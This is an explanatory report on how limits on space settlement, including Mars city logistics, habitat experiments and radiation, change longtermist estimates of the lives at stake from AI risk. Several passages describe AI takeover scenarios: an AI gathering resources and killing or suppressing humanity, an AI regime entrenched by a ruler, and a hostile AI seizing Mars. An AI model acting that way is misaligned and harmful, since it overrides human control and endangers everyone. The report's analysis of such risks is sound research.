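# How physical limits on space settlement change estimates of the stakes of AI risk

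## How the size of the future enters estimates of the stakes of AI risk

The stakes of AI risk are the value that the world would lose, or that would come under other control, if advanced artificial intelligence caused a catastrophe. The smallest estimates count only the people alive today, about eight billion. The largest also count everyone who might live later, nearly all of them beyond Earth, either in settlements around the Sun and other stars or as software on computers powered by starlight. These estimates depend partly on an ethical judgment about how much people who do not yet exist matter. They also depend on physics, engineering and biology, because those future lives are possible only if someone or something can live, travel and build in space.

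Most of these estimates come from philosophers, who use a few special terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) uses a similar definition. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or nearly most, in today's important choices. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends a precise version of this view, in which the far future begins about a hundred years after the decision. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) uses the word more loosely, for the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

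Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which AI could bring about such a loss. In a takeover, an AI system far more capable than people pursues its own aims, gathers resources, and kills humanity or permanently suppresses it. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian ruler uses AI to dominate the world and then hands control to an AI successor with the same goals. Either future could still be large, and an AI that took over might well settle other star systems, because more resources help with almost any goal. The stakes therefore include value that goes to whoever takes control as well as value that is lost entirely, and how far space settlement can reach affects both.

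### Multiplying a loss by a probability

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, introduce the arithmetic with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. In general, expected value is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. (Here the only other possible value is zero, so it adds nothing.)

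Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is 10 million (10^7) centuries, so 10^17 people would live in that time. A 0.1% chance of that future gives an expected 10^14, or 100 trillion, lives. The value of a precaution is this number multiplied by the amount the precaution reduces the risk of extinction. Greaves and colleagues use an estimate that a system for deflecting asteroids would halve this century's risk of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction of one in two million by 10^14 lives gives an expected 50 million lives saved.

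In this calculation, the value of reducing extinction risk is proportional to the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider a precaution that lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. If 10^14 lives are still to come, the precaution is worth a million lives. If 10^24 are still to come, it is worth 10^16 lives. The second value is ten billion times larger solely because of the assumed number of future people.

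The sum also requires two moral premises, that a life in the far future counts as much as a life now and that bringing a good life into existence is a benefit. People with a person-affecting view reject the second premise. They care about making people's lives good but don't think creating more good lives is a benefit. For them, the harm of extinction is mostly limited to the people it kills, whatever the facts about space. Greaves and colleagues think that even these people should worry about AI, since a lasting AI regime could shape the lives of people who will exist anyway.

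People today could affect lives so far off by changing the chance that the world enters a state that persists. Greaves and colleagues picture a golf ball that the wind pushes around a putting green. Most pushes make no lasting difference, but if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such lasting state, and rule by an AI that can copy itself indefinitely is perhaps another. A small change now in the chance of entering such a state would still matter a billion years later, which is why the calculation includes the whole length of the future.

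### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom started from delay. How many lives does humanity forgo for every century in which it puts off settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way? The answer takes three inputs:

- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
- A planet-sized computer that drew on the resources of one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
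- A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations a second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds running at the same time. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer per second. These people would be digital minds, which run on computers and could be copied from human brains or built as AI. Bostrom adds that simulating enough of a world for them to live in would take little extra computing.

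Bostrom regards the figure as a lower bound because it relies only on kinds of machine already sketched. He did not use an earlier estimate of 10^46 lives a century as a lower bound, because it assumed a civilisation that could use all of the supercluster's lost entropy, which no known technology comes near to doing. The sketch behind the 10^42 is weak support, though, since it comes from a 2002 manuscript by R. J. Bradbury about star-powered computers and presupposes mature nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule.

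For readers who doubt that computers could host minds, Bostrom offers a second figure. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 of them, and more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. Bostrom calls this the most conservative estimate, and it is fifteen orders of magnitude below the digital one. But he assumes the figure of ten billion people per star without deriving it. In effect, the estimate requires every star to have a planet like Earth, and people to be able to reach it and raise children there.

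Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, even if settling one second sooner would allow 10^29 more lives. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If the resources in reach will last one billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point adds one percentage point to the chance of getting any of them. That reduction is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, or more if the galaxies last longer. Real decisions about technology move its arrival by years or decades. A ten-year delay wastes one part in a hundred million of the resources, so ten years of extra caution are worthwhile if they lower the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

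The number of stars cancels out of that comparison because it appears on both sides, so the result depends only on how long the future lasts. If a civilisation never left Earth but survived until the planet became uninhabitable, a billion years from now, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of ten million years. Obstacles to space settlement can therefore shrink Bostrom's totals enormously without changing the ranking of safety above speed.

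Bostrom names views on which the ranking weakens. On a person-affecting view, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each living person, making it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with that view has a reason to want speed as well as safety if some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars. The argument otherwise holds on a fairly wide range of views, including those that modestly discount the future, as long as some large part of what is good adds up across people.

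Bostrom's later totals are larger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that humanity could eventually reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars. They write that these stars could support something like 10^35 biological lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or 10^58 or more digital ones. They assume no other civilisation has got there first. In 2003 Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster partly because that assumption becomes riskier as the region grows.

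The old and new biological figures differ mostly because the 10^23 is a population at one time and the 10^35 is a total over all time. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reaches the 10^35 by assuming that one star in ten has a planet that people can live on or make liveable, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. With 10^20 stars, that gives 10^19 planets × 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^35 lives. The digital total comes from a count of computer operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, gives about 10^85 operations for everything within reach, which works out at around 10^27 for each simulated life.

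### Six futures, from Earth to the Milky Way

Bostrom's figures describe how many people could exist. Calculating an expected value also requires futures of different sizes, each with its own probability. Greaves and MacAskill use six, taken from Newberry's technical report *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). The size of each future is its duration multiplied by a carrying capacity, the largest population that a place can support over the long run.

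| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives | Credence at which this row alone supplies 10^24 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | none is high enough |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | none is high enough |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 1 in a million |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 1 in 10^12 |
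| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 1 in 10^21 |

The Earth row is the best grounded. Newberry treats a million years as a reasonable natural lifespan for humanity, given how long other mammal species last and how rare natural catastrophes are, and multiplies it by the 11 billion people the United Nations projects for 2100. Human-made dangers could shorten that lifespan, but Newberry keeps the figure because technology might also protect humanity for hundreds of millions of years.

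For the Solar System the method changes. Newberry assumes that energy sets the ceiling. The Sun's output is about two billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the Solar System gets two billion times Earth's population, about 2 × 10^19 people. They would not live on planets, for the most part. Newberry expects them to build habitats in open space, where construction takes less energy than it does at the bottom of a planet's gravity and there is no weather. The duration is an average between one million years and the five billion that the Sun has left. (That average, 2.5 billion years, applies with or without digital minds. The different durations in the two Solar System rows seem to be a matter of rounding.)

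This calculation omits the cost of building habitats and what people would need to stay healthy and have children in them. Newberry says explicitly that the scenario requires humanity to fill the Solar System to its carrying capacity. To support its plausibility, he cites the uncrewed craft already sent to the planets and the plans that agencies and companies have for Mars. These are decent evidence for some kind of presence in space, but weak evidence for two billion Earths' worth of people.

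The estimates in the digital rows also start from energy. Newberry allots 1% of the available sunlight to digital minds and assumes each uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain. At that rate, 1% of the Sun's output would run about 10^23 minds. Bostrom's 2003 inputs imply 10^25 per star, so the two estimates agree to within a factor of 100, which is close for this literature.

The carrying capacity in the biological Milky Way row does not match Newberry's description of it, which is the Solar System's capacity multiplied by the number of stars in the galaxy, about 10^11. That product is around 10^30 lives a century, but Newberry writes 10^25, and Greaves and MacAskill repeat the figure. By the stated method, the row's total would be 10^41 instead of 10^36. The error makes the estimate smaller, and the row stays below the digital one in either case, so it has little effect on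 what follows. It does suggest that any single exponent here may be unreliable. Newberry's report also has two rows for the whole reachable universe, with 10^45 biological and 10^54 digital lives, which Greaves and MacAskill leave out.

Greaves and MacAskill's paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), written for the same collection, cites a 2023 draft of the chapter for a range of 10^18 to 10^45 future people. Both figures are also in the 2021 paper, so they did not change between the two versions.

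### Why the largest scenario dominates

Assigning a low credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) to the grand scenarios does little to limit their effect on the expected number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone with a 0.01% credence that biological humanity fills the Milky Way. That person's expected number of future lives is at least 0.0001 × 10^36 = 10^32, even if everything else they believe about the future is gloomy. An Earthbound future that was certain to happen would add only 10^14.

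A small credence in a very large future can change the expected number of future people far more than a large credence in none. A 50% credence that there will be no future people halves the expected number. But if someone expects ten billion people a century for a million years, giving a 1% credence to a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies their expected number by about a hundred. Because probabilities range only from zero to one, while the totals in the table span 31 orders of magnitude, the largest total with non-negligible credence determines the expected number.

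Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24, which they use as their main estimate. They have some sympathy with the objection that this number rests on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also run their argument with two lower estimates. The low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence that biological beings will settle the Solar System, and no credence in digital minds or in anything beyond the Solar System. The restricted estimate, 10^14, counts only future beings on Earth. They use all three to estimate the value of work on AI safety and other risks.

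The last column of the table shows how likely each scenario must be to yield the main estimate of 10^24 lives. No Earthbound scenario reaches that figure, even if it is certain to happen and includes digital minds, so anyone who uses the figure has assumed some chance of large-scale settlement in space. A one in a thousand chance of biological settlement across the Solar System is enough, as is a one in 10^21 chance of digital minds settling the Milky Way.

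This makes it hard for evidence against space settlement to lower the stakes. If someone gives biological settlement of the Milky Way a 1% chance, then learns how hard it is and drops to 0.01%, the expected number of future people falls only from 10^34 to 10^32. Evidence that human bodies are poorly suited to space has an even smaller effect on someone who takes digital minds seriously. If they remove both biological space rows but keep a modest credence in the digital ones, the sum barely changes, because the digital rows supplied almost all of it. The future people in space would then all be digital.

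An obstacle can lower the estimate substantially in a few ways. It can show that a scenario is impossible, or so nearly impossible that the credence falls by many orders of magnitude. It can show that the scenario is possible but much smaller than its row in the table. Or it can push the credence down to a level at which a person decides, as a matter of principle, to stop counting. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their own case may depend on how one treats very small probabilities. (The philosopher Christian Tarsney has built a fuller model, which computes the value of reducing risk with and without settlement.)

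### Physical, engineering and biological limits

Greaves and MacAskill defend the rows of their table that assume space settlement mainly by claiming that there are "currently no known obstacles to the viability of space settlement". They add that near-certainty that it won't happen would be overconfident, and suggest that discovering that civilisation had spread across many solar systems would be less surprising than winning the lottery.

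A few paragraphs later, the claim narrows to there being no known "scientific" obstacles. Newberry makes a still narrower claim, that physics sets no hard barriers to settling the Solar System, which does not show that anyone will settle it. One of the two works that Greaves and MacAskill cite for feasibility, by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, is about automated spacecraft that copy themselves, and Bostrom and colleagues cite it for that. It is good support for the digital rows but has little bearing on whether people can live and have children in the places the machines reach.

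This report tests the claim against five projects of increasing reach: a Mars city where children are born, a crewed starship, a self-replicating probe (a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds), a Dyson swarm (a vast number of separate collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light), and expansion to other galaxies. The first two are forms of biological settlement, which means permanent, self-sustaining human populations away from Earth. The other three could be forms of digital expansion, in which machines settle space without living humans, with or without digital minds aboard.

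These projects face obstacles from physical law, engineering and biology, and the distinction matters because what overcomes one kind of obstacle may not overcome another. Physical law is fixed, so a superintelligent engineer would face the same physical limits as a human one. Nothing travels faster than light, whose speed, written c, is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A star gives off a limited amount of power. Vinding's *The future of growth* reports a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that computers whose power kept doubling every two years would reach the theoretical limits of computation within 250 years.

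Engineering limits concern what people know how to build and can afford. Nobody has built a ship that could carry a crew to another star, or a machine that copies itself from raw rock, but no law of physics forbids either. A single problem often involves both physical and engineering limits. For example, physics sets a minimum of 4.5 × 10^14 joules for bringing one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c), whatever the engine. How much more energy a real engine would waste, and whether anyone could supply that energy, are engineering questions.

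Biological limits come from the human need for air, food, gravity or a substitute, protection from radiation, and a way to conceive, bear and raise healthy children. Technology can ease some of these limits. A rotating habitat imitates gravity, thick walls stop radiation, and medicine might one day adapt the body itself. A civilisation of digital minds would avoid the biological limits altogether, if such minds are possible and their lives count morally as human lives do. Greaves and MacAskill think both plausible, and they use "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not.

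Better technology, including AI, can loosen the engineering and biological limits but not the physical ones. Bostrom and colleagues expect that strongly superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across the board, would bring space colonisation technology to maturity within some years, including probes that travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light. This is a forecast, and no one has shown that design and manufacture on such a scale could happen so fast. Still, anyone who worries about an AI capable of taking over the world already assumes that it would be very good at engineering, so it would be inconsistent to estimate the stakes as if that AI were limited to present-day rockets.

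The same reply works less well for biology. A faster designer can produce a better engine sooner, but learning whether children conceived on Mars grow into healthy adults probably requires waiting for them to grow up.

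## A self-sustaining city on Mars

A city on Mars is self-sustaining if its people survive when ships from Earth stop coming. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev 2026) uses a stricter test: the population must raise healthy new generations and renew its equipment and supplies without importing anything essential. Nobody knows whether people can safely have children in Mars's weak gravity and strong radiation. Even if they can, the city must also meet many engineering requirements.

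Large stores can make a city look self-sustaining for years. The number of years a store lasts is its usable amount divided by the yearly shortfall. In one of Turyshev's examples, 1,000 people recycle 98% of their personal water and have no local source to replace the rest, so a 200-tonne reserve lasts them just under seven years. The city lasts only until the first essential item runs out, so a city with a century's supply of water would still fail in year five if its last pump broke then.

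### What 1,000 residents would need

Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates what a settlement of 1,000 people would need. Many of the inputs are design assumptions, and some ranges are wide (10 to 50 tonnes of equipment per resident, for example), but the central case gives a useful sense of scale.

It assumes 30 tonnes of equipment per resident, half of it industrial machinery, vehicles and tools. Food for two years and the initial air supply add 572 tonnes. If each lander carries 20 tonnes of cargo, shipping everything from Earth takes 1,529 landings. Robotic missions have so far landed payloads of about one tonne. Efficient flights to Mars are possible only every 26 months, so even with 100 successful landings at each opportunity, the deliveries would take 32 years. If Mars itself supplied 90% of the equipment, 179 landings would be enough, but the settlers or their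 robots would have to make 27,000 tonnes of hardware there.

Equipment also wears out, at about 5% a year in this model. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes a year never completes the city, because at about 20,000 tonnes the annual wear equals the factory's output. A factory that makes 3,000 tonnes a year completes it in about 13 years. After that, the city needs 1,510 tonnes of new equipment every year to stay the same size.

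The city uses an average of 11.8 megawatts of electricity to support its residents, more than half of it to light crops. Making its own replacement equipment raises this to 19.5 megawatts, or almost 20 kilowatts per person. NASA has asked industry for a lunar reactor that produces at least 100 kilowatts. The city would need 195 reactors of 100 kilowatts each. Solar panels are an alternative, but sunlight at Mars is only about 43% as strong as at Earth's orbit, and dust can reduce it further.

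The residents consume 35 kilograms of oxygen an hour. MOXIE, an experiment on a NASA rover, showed that a machine can make oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, though its peak output was 12 grams an hour. Recycling would greatly reduce the amount the city had to make. Carbon dioxide is a more urgent problem, because if its removal stopped in a sealed habitat of 100,000 cubic metres, the gas would reach an illustrative safety limit in about 16 hours. Nitrogen is easier to maintain, because the city would lose only about five tonnes a year through leaks and airlocks, and fairly ordinary equipment could replace that from the Martian air.

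Even if the city recycled 98% of its water, it would lose 29 tonnes a year and have to replace it, probably from buried ice. Repairs matter as much as the recycling rate. If the treatment plant is down for ten days in every 35, its capacity must be at least 40% above the normal flow, or untreated water will build up until it overflows any tank.

Feeding the city takes about 50 square metres of crops per person, or five hectares in all. Less than 2% of the electricity used by the lamps becomes food energy, which explains why the power demand is so large. If every crop failed and took 120 days to recover, the city would need 74 tonnes of stored dry food.

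Farmers couldn't plant directly in Martian soil. NASA's Phoenix lander measured about 0.5% perchlorate, a salt that is toxic to people and stunts some crops, in the soil at the one site it tested. Turyshev describes an experiment on imitation Martian soil in which heating to 470 °C removed nearly all the perchlorate, as did three rounds of washing followed by distillation. Washing takes 15 tonnes of circulating water per tonne of soil. Bacteria that break down perchlorate worked better over the first three cycles, then almost stopped working. Growing crops in water avoids most of the problem, so toxic soil would make farming harder but probably wouldn't prevent it.

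Spare parts are harder to make locally. A factory network could make 99% of the city's equipment by weight and still depend completely on Earth for the last 1%, which would include electronics, seals, catalysts and drug ingredients. Turyshev models a plant that makes 100 tonnes of products a year. Over ten years it cuts deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but at full output it still needs 16 tonnes of imports a year. Stored medicines could also expire before the next shipment. A Mars city that missed one delivery would wait 52 months between shipments, and of 91 medicines on the International Space Station with shelf-life records, 54 had a labelled life of 36 months or less.

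No physical law forbids any of this. Turyshev regards pilot plants and habitats that depend on Earth as credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years, with broad industrial renewal taking several decades more. Turyshev concludes that full independence "cannot yet be dated".

### Closed habitats so far

The best-known attempt to seal people inside a working ecosystem is Biosphere 2, a glass complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years, growing most of their food. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the bare concrete absorbed much of it first, a reaction the designers had not anticipated.

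Smaller and simpler systems have done better. BIOS-3, a 315-cubic-metre facility in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, housed crews of up to three for as long as six months in the 1970s and 1980s. Algae and crops grown under lamps renewed nearly all the air, and the facility recycled most of the water, but some of the crew's food, including dried meat, came from outside. In Lunar Palace 365, a 370-day experiment in Beijing in 2017 and 2018, eight volunteers took turns living in the habitat, four at a time. Turyshev reports that the habitat recycled 98.2% of its materials by mass and recovered all the oxygen and all the water people used.

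These experiments suggest that closed air and water loops are achievable, at least for a handful of people over about a year. But the power, lamps, pumps and sensors came from outside, so the experiments didn't test the industry needed to keep a recycling system running.

The space station's machines, by contrast, work in real spaceflight. They recover about 98% of the water they collect, and crews have lived on the station continuously since 2000. But cargo ships bring the food and spare parts, and the station recovers a smaller share of its oxygen than of its water. It combines exhaled carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make water and methane, then vents the methane, losing hydrogen that it could have used to recover more oxygen.

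### The size of the workforce

In 2020 Jean-Marc Salotti, a professor at the Bordeaux Institut National Polytechnique, put the smallest viable settlement at 110 people. In his model, the minimum is the smallest group whose available working hours cover the hours that survival requires. The model's key term, the "sharing factor", measures how far one person's work can serve others. IFLScience explains that the factor is high for managing water, since everyone can benefit from the same effort, and low for farming, since more people need more food. A larger group can also specialise and use better tools.

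The result depends on how simple the settlers' technology can be and on how many hours each job would take on Mars, which nobody has measured. Turyshev calculates that keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.87 full-time workers, allowing for leave and training. At that rate, 110 people could staff 22 such posts if they were all healthy, working-age adults and did no other work. Doctors, reactor operators and life-support engineers would quickly fill those posts, leaving nobody to make computer chips.

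A later model put the minimum initial population even lower, at 22, as quoted by Readly (2023). The model, from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), simulates settlers with four personality types who do the essential jobs and deal with accidents. The simulation covers only 28 years, counts a colony of ten as stable, and gives the colonists plenty of resources. Its creators say they could not validate the values because there is no Mars colony to compare them with. The figure may help estimate crew size at a supplied outpost, but it is weak evidence about whether a city could survive alone.

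Neither estimate includes the full chain of mines, refineries, chip plants and drug factories behind modern life-support equipment. With present methods, that chain probably needs many thousands of workers, and perhaps millions. (Avoiding inbreeding also requires a minimum population, but that limit matters more for a starship.) Better robots and AI could enormously reduce the number of people needed, although the city would also have to make the chips and motors for these machines.

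### SpaceX's and NASA's plans in late 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has long described a Mars city as its purpose. In February 2026, Musk announced that the company was setting Mars aside to concentrate on the Moon (Wicho, 2026, *SpaceX aparca lo de ir a Marte para centrarse en la Luna*). His stated reason was that the Moon is only days away. *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (Hi-News.ru, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives March 2027 as the target for an uncrewed Moon landing.

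SpaceX hasn't dropped Mars altogether. In May it announced a two-year crewed flyby of the planet but gave no date (Wicho, 2026, *SpaceX anuncia la primera (e inverosímil) misión tripulada de un Starship*). By July Musk was aiming for a city on the Moon within ten years and the first shipments of material to Mars within seven (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, *New York Post*).

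All of this depends on Starship, a very large rocket that SpaceX designed to be fully reusable. It first reached orbit on its 14th test flight, on September 28, 2026, and released 26 satellites. That flight ended early because an engine shut down during the ascent, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). In November the 15th flight deployed another 26 satellites and lasted about 22 hours. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the launch tower then caught the returning spacecraft in its mechanical arms for the first time. The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the sea.

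That is progress towards cheap launches, but a trip to the Moon or Mars also requires refuelling in orbit, which neither flight attempted. A March 2026 audit that Turyshev cites described more than ten tanker flights for one lunar landing. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the number is still unknown and that the plan involves refuelling in two separate orbits.

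NASA's near-term plans are also for the Moon. The agency aims to test landers in Earth orbit in 2027 (Artemis III) and to put two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in early 2028 (Artemis IV). No agency or company has a funded programme to build a Mars city that could survive without Earth.

### Sceptics and advocates

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, make the best-known sceptical case in *A City on Mars* (2023). They think settling space in the next few decades would be a mistake. Scientists know little about human reproduction in space, and closed ecosystems have received far less attention than rockets. International law is unclear about who may own what, so a race for territory could make war on Earth more likely. The Weinersmiths also reject the idea of Mars as an escape, because even an Earth badly damaged by climate change or nuclear war would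 be far easier to live on. They don't claim that settlement is impossible, but they advise spending a long time on the science first and then going in large numbers.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker criticises the broader hope that space will allow growth to continue forever. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, a very favourable review of the book, summarises his argument that exponential growth always ends because the resources within reach are finite. The reviewer also finds it ironic that settlement advocates disparage sustainability, since people in a sealed habitat would depend on recycling more than anyone else. The point about finite resources is correct, but it barely changes Newberry's estimates of future lives, which already cap each population.

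Advocates usually answer that Mars has the raw materials and that the remaining problem is cost. Donofrio and Kirk (2021), in *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony*, say that Mars offers everything needed for self-sufficiency. They assume that settlers will find water and fertiliser and that shipping from Earth costs $500 a kilogram. At that price, delivering the 30,600 tonnes in Turyshev's fully imported case would cost about $15 billion, less than NASA spends in a year. But Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, puts the 2018 price on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket at $2,720 a kilogram, and that only covers delivery to low Earth orbit.

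Cheaper transport would make a Mars city more likely, but it could delay the city's independence. Turyshev points out that the less an imported part costs, the longer a local factory takes to pay for itself. Gottlieb adds that independence faces a political obstacle, because the people who pay for an independent colony won't live to see its main benefit. In a survey Gottlieb cites, respondents would give up 45 lives a century from now to save one today, so elected governments may not fund such a colony as a safety measure.

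The Weinersmiths seem right about the coming decades, and the advocates have a reasonable case that the remaining problems are engineering problems. A delay of several centuries makes almost no difference to estimates that cover a million years or more, unless a catastrophe comes first.

### What a second planet adds to the totals

Even a complete success on Mars would directly add little to the number of future lives. If Mars held ten billion people for a million years, it would only double Newberry's Earthbound total, from 10^14 lives to 2 × 10^14. That population is a generous assumption, because at Turyshev's figure of almost 20 kilowatts per person, it would use about ten times as much power as humanity uses today. A city of one million would add only 10^10 lives over the same period, or 0.01% of the Earth total.

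Doubling the Earthbound total barely narrows the gap to Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24. Newberry's much larger Solar System total comes almost entirely from habitats in open space.

Rotating space habitats would need closed air and water loops, local food and a complete industry, as a Martian city would. The city would therefore test whether people can live permanently away from Earth. Its success would be good evidence for the larger biological scenarios, though there are other routes to them, such as building habitats near Earth first. Rotating habitats might still work if the city failed because of Mars's low gravity, but if it failed because no small society could make its own electronics, the habitats would face the same problem until they became very large.

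### Mars as a refuge

Musk and many other advocates value Mars mainly as insurance against extinction. In Gottlieb's version of the argument, a catastrophe causes extinction only if it reaches every group of people. Groups are much less likely to perish together if disaster in one doesn't necessarily cause disaster in another. Space colonies would be independent in this way, so they would lower the risk.

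The argument depends mostly on the last premise, which requires the city to be self-sustaining before the catastrophe happens. To illustrate the effect of delay, Turyshev assumes a 1% chance, spread evenly over a century, that Earth's population is lost, and a 90% chance that a refuge would survive. The refuge would lower the risk of total extinction by 0.9 percentage points if it were ready at once, but by only 0.63 if it took 30 years to become independent. With 10^14 lives at stake, the smaller reduction amounts to 6 × 10^11 expected lives, about 60 times what a city of a million people would add directly. Achieving that gain would require the survivors to grow back into a large civilisation.

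Refuges on Earth might provide much of the same protection for less money. Gottlieb quotes Seth Baum and colleagues, who study catastrophic risks, as saying that refuges in space are "unlikely to be advantageous" if safety is the only goal. Gottlieb replies that bunkers wouldn't protect against a massive asteroid impact, and that better technology may change the comparison. In a pandemic or a nuclear winter, an underground shelter on Earth would have the advantages of breathable air outside and normal gravity.

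A refuge on Mars would probably protect people less from AI than from many other risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that some risks are correlated across planets, meaning that if they strike one they are more likely to strike others. Disease and war are partly correlated. Ord considers unaligned artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable AI whose goals conflict with human ones) "almost completely correlated", so it would probably reach every settlement. Gottlieb accepts that this may be so but replies that space settlement could still remove the uncorrelated part of the total risk. That is a fair defence of settlement in general, but it doesn't show that settlement would reduce the risk from AI.

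In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Rendall disputes Ord's claim. Rendall argues that a hostile AI can send itself to another planet as information only if someone there receives it. Some groups might settle space to get away from Earth, and might cut off communication or use a superintelligence of their own to guard against intrusion. Others might give up modern technology or lose it in a disaster. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a large future.

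Commenters on the post raised two strong objections. One was that a hostile AI doesn't need a receiver, because it could send an automated weapon, which is much easier than sending a colony. Rendall answered that such an attack would require strange motives and that distance would give the defenders time to prepare. But an AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would have an ordinary reason to take Mars, whether or not it cared about the people there. Mars is also close enough for a spacecraft to reach in well under a year, and a habitat that needs working machines to keep its air breathable is easy to destroy.

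The other objection was that settlers on another planet would need technology at least as advanced as today's to survive, and might long depend on Earth for manufactured goods. This rules out Rendall's low-technology survivors on Mars, since people without working air equipment would die within days. It also makes it difficult for high-technology survivors to stay isolated. In the *New York Post* story, Jim Cantrell, a founding member of SpaceX's team, expects robots to build the settlement before any humans arrive. Such a city would depend from the start on software and computers from Earth, which are the most likely route for a hostile AI to reach it.

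One commenter defended settlement by arguing that a colony could be useful without being fully independent. It could outlast a temporary disaster such as a nuclear winter and then send people back to Earth. But after an AI takeover, there might be no safe Earth to return to. The survivors would be confined to Mars, while the AI controlled Earth and could expand to the rest of the Solar System and beyond. Even if Rendall is right that an isolated city could survive, it would probably preserve a future about the size of Newberry's Earthbound one, and nearly all of the 10^24 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate would remain out of reach.

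## Human bodies and childbirth away from Earth

A settlement in space lasts only if its adults stay healthy enough to run it and its children grow up healthy enough to replace them. Decades of crewed missions have taught doctors a fair amount about how adults fare in space, though very few people have stayed longer than a year at a time. Doctors know much less about pregnancy in space and almost nothing about childhood there. The two main physical hazards are radiation and weak gravity.

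### Radiation and shielding

Galactic cosmic rays are fast atomic nuclei from beyond the Solar System, mostly hydrogen, with some helium and a few heavier elements such as iron. They arrive constantly and damage the cells they pass through. Solar particles come in bursts after eruptions on the Sun. *Spaceborne and spaceborn* (Holden, 2025), a review of pregnancy on interplanetary flights, reports that a burst can raise the dose rate a hundredfold to a thousandfold for tens or hundreds of hours. Spacecraft walls stop the slower solar particles, and a crew can wait out the rest in a well-shielded shelter. Cosmic rays are harder to stop. Earth's magnetic field partly protects astronauts in low orbit, so their health records probably understate the danger farther out.

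Radiation doses to people are usually given in millisieverts (mSv), which account for how much harm each kind of radiation does to tissue. NASA's Curiosity rover measured 1.84 mSv a day on the way to Mars and 0.64 mSv a day on the surface, according to Scientific American. Space Daily's *Radiation Exposure Associated with a Trip to Mars Calculated* estimates a dose of about 660 mSv for the flights there and back, which exceeds NASA's career limit of 600 mSv for an astronaut. Someone living on the open surface of Mars would receive about 234 mSv a year and pass that limit in just over two and a half years. The rover took these readings near a peak of solar activity, when the Sun deflects more cosmic rays than usual, so the dose would be higher in other years.

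Cancer is the best-understood risk for adults. NASA JPL's *Data From NASA Rover's Voyage to Mars Aids Planning* associates a radiation dose of 1,000 mSv, accumulated over time, with a 5% increase in the risk of developing a fatal cancer. Many volunteers would accept that risk for a single expedition, but a child on Mars would be exposed to radiation from conception onwards, and a developing body is more sensitive. US safety rules limit the fetus of a radiation worker to 5 mSv over the entire pregnancy, a dose reached in eight days on the Martian surface. This limit is deliberately cautious and well below the doses known to cause malformations, but it suggests that pregnant women on Mars would have to live behind thick shielding.

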